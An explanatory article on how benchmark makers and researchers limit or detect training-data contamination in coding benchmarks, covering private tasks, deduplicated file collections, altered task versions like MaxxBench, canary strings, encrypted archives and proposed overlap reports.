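Real-SWE also uses private company code, which its makers licensed from businesses. In Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), the best configuration, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code, scored 38.8% over eight attempts at each of ten tasks. Similar models score far higher on public benchmarks, but with so few tasks, replacing one could change the Real-SWE score by as much as 10 points. The tasks may also be harder than most bug fixes, since they involve billing, taxes and moving customers between systems.

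Other benchmark makers write new tasks for public projects. DeepSWE has 113 such tasks in 91 open-source repositories, and Epoch AI notes that their solutions were never merged into the projects. A corpus can therefore contain an entire project without containing the solution. With SWE-bench, any snapshot taken after the fix may include the corrected code. A model may still have learned much of a DeepSWE project's code in training, and the tasks and solutions can leak into training corpora once people can download them.

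*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tries to prevent prior exposure by keeping 76 of its 100 expert-written tasks private. It also compares the tasks with 93 public benchmark datasets. This check can show that a task wasn't copied from those datasets, but it can't rule out that someone has posted a similar exercise elsewhere.

### Files checked against open corpora

Researchers who study how models complete or memorize code often need ordinary files that a model hasn't trained on. Popescu built StackLessV2, a collection of Java files, for use with models trained on The Stack v2. The files come from about 10,000 copyleft repositories created by April 2024. Popescu removed exact and near duplicates of files in The Stack v2.

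*The Heap*, from the same Delft research group (AISE-TUDelft), extends the method to 57 languages and several open corpora. It flags duplicates separately for each corpus instead of deleting them, which leaves more files for researchers to use. For example, a researcher testing a model trained on RedPajama can exclude the files that also occur in RedPajama and keep those that occur only in other corpora.

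The flags are good evidence that a corpus contains no copy of a whole file. They are much weaker evidence about parts of files, because MinHash comparisons can miss a function that someone has pasted into a much longer file. They also don't measure exposure to libraries, since a Java file can be absent from The Stack v2 even though the corpus contains thousands of programs that call the same functions. The flags cover only the corpora that the group checked, so a researcher using the later Stack v3 would have to run a new comparison.

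The flags are close to useless for judging whether a closed corpus contains a file. Many of The Heap's files are missing from The Stack v2 mainly because BigCode excluded copyleft repositories. A company that doesn't exclude such repositories may have trained on every file in The Heap, since all the files came from public GitHub repositories.

### Changing the requirements of known tasks

Another approach is to change tasks that may have leaked so that their original solutions are no longer correct. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updates the solutions and tests to match. For example, a task might now require lowercase filenames, so an agent that reproduces the original solution would fail.

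Qin and colleagues ran two models on both versions of the tasks with the same agent program. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Qin and colleagues suggest that models may be overfitting to particular benchmarks.

One possible explanation is that a model trained on a DeepSWE task reproduces the solution it memorized and misses the new requirement. Kimi K3.1 Pro behaved similarly on Terminal-Bench, where it followed old test rules after researchers had changed the task to contradict them.

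Narrow training could cause the same drop without any leaked tasks. A developer might train a model on thousands of exercises made to resemble DeepSWE, so it learns which details such tasks usually check. The model could then do well on the originals but miss an unusual requirement. Qin and colleagues call this "benchmaxxing" and distinguish it from training on the test tasks themselves.

The altered tasks may instead just be harder. If each change added one requirement that agents meet 82% of the time, and everything else stayed the same, DeepSeek's score would fall to 62% and Kimi's to 69%. Both are very close to the actual results, so the scores alone are no reason to prefer memory as an explanation. The new tests could also contain mistakes that the original tests don't.

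The failed solutions would be more informative. If most of them implemented the old requirement where it conflicts with the new one, memory or narrow training would be a more likely explanation. If they failed in unrelated places, the tasks may have become harder. As a control, researchers could also make similar changes to newly written tasks that no model has seen and measure how far scores fall.

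MaxxBench's altered tasks use the same repositories, so a model can still use what it already knows about the project. Projects with new names test reliance on that knowledge more directly. Altered tasks also stop being new once someone publishes them, and a developer can train on both versions.

### Canary strings, locked answers and overlap reports

Some precautions are meant to keep tasks out of training data without changing them. OpenAI recommends password protection for posted datasets, in addition to canary strings. A crawler can't read answers stored in an encrypted archive. Neither method changes what a model has learned about a library.

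These precautions work best for tasks that weren't public before. They do little for SWE-bench, because its makers can't add a canary to Django's repository or encrypt a fix that Django has already published. They also depend on every user's cooperation, since one person can decrypt the answers and post them without the canary.

GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, comes in a password-protected archive and includes a canary string, but ERNIE-5.5-Flash still wrote out 34.6% of the questions with all the options and the correct answer. Baidu may not have filtered for the canary, or it may have collected copies that didn't contain it. The other three models that Qin and colleagues tested wrote out none. Their developers may have filtered the questions out, or the models may have seen them but not memorized them well enough to repeat them.

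Nobody seems to have published a count of how many developers filter for canaries, and developers of closed models rarely describe their filters in enough detail for outsiders to tell whether they do. Researchers don't appear to be much more careful with their own test data. Popescu cites a review in which only 10% of studies involving language models had removed duplicates between their data and the models' training data.

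An overlap report would provide some of the missing information by listing the benchmarks a developer searched for, the stages of training it searched, what counted as a match, how many tasks it found, and scores with and without those tasks. BigCode's account of StarCoder2 comes fairly close. It names the benchmark texts that the filter searched for and the sources it skipped, so readers can see that the filter didn't search for SWE-bench. Qin and colleagues want such reports to become routine.

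Outsiders would still have to trust a report on a closed corpus, because they can't repeat the search, and a developer that looked only for exact text could truthfully report almost no overlap. But a specific claim would give them something they could try to disprove. If Baidu reported that it had removed HumanEval from ERNIE's training data, the model's ability to write out 96% of the tasks with their solutions would be strong evidence that the removal had failed.
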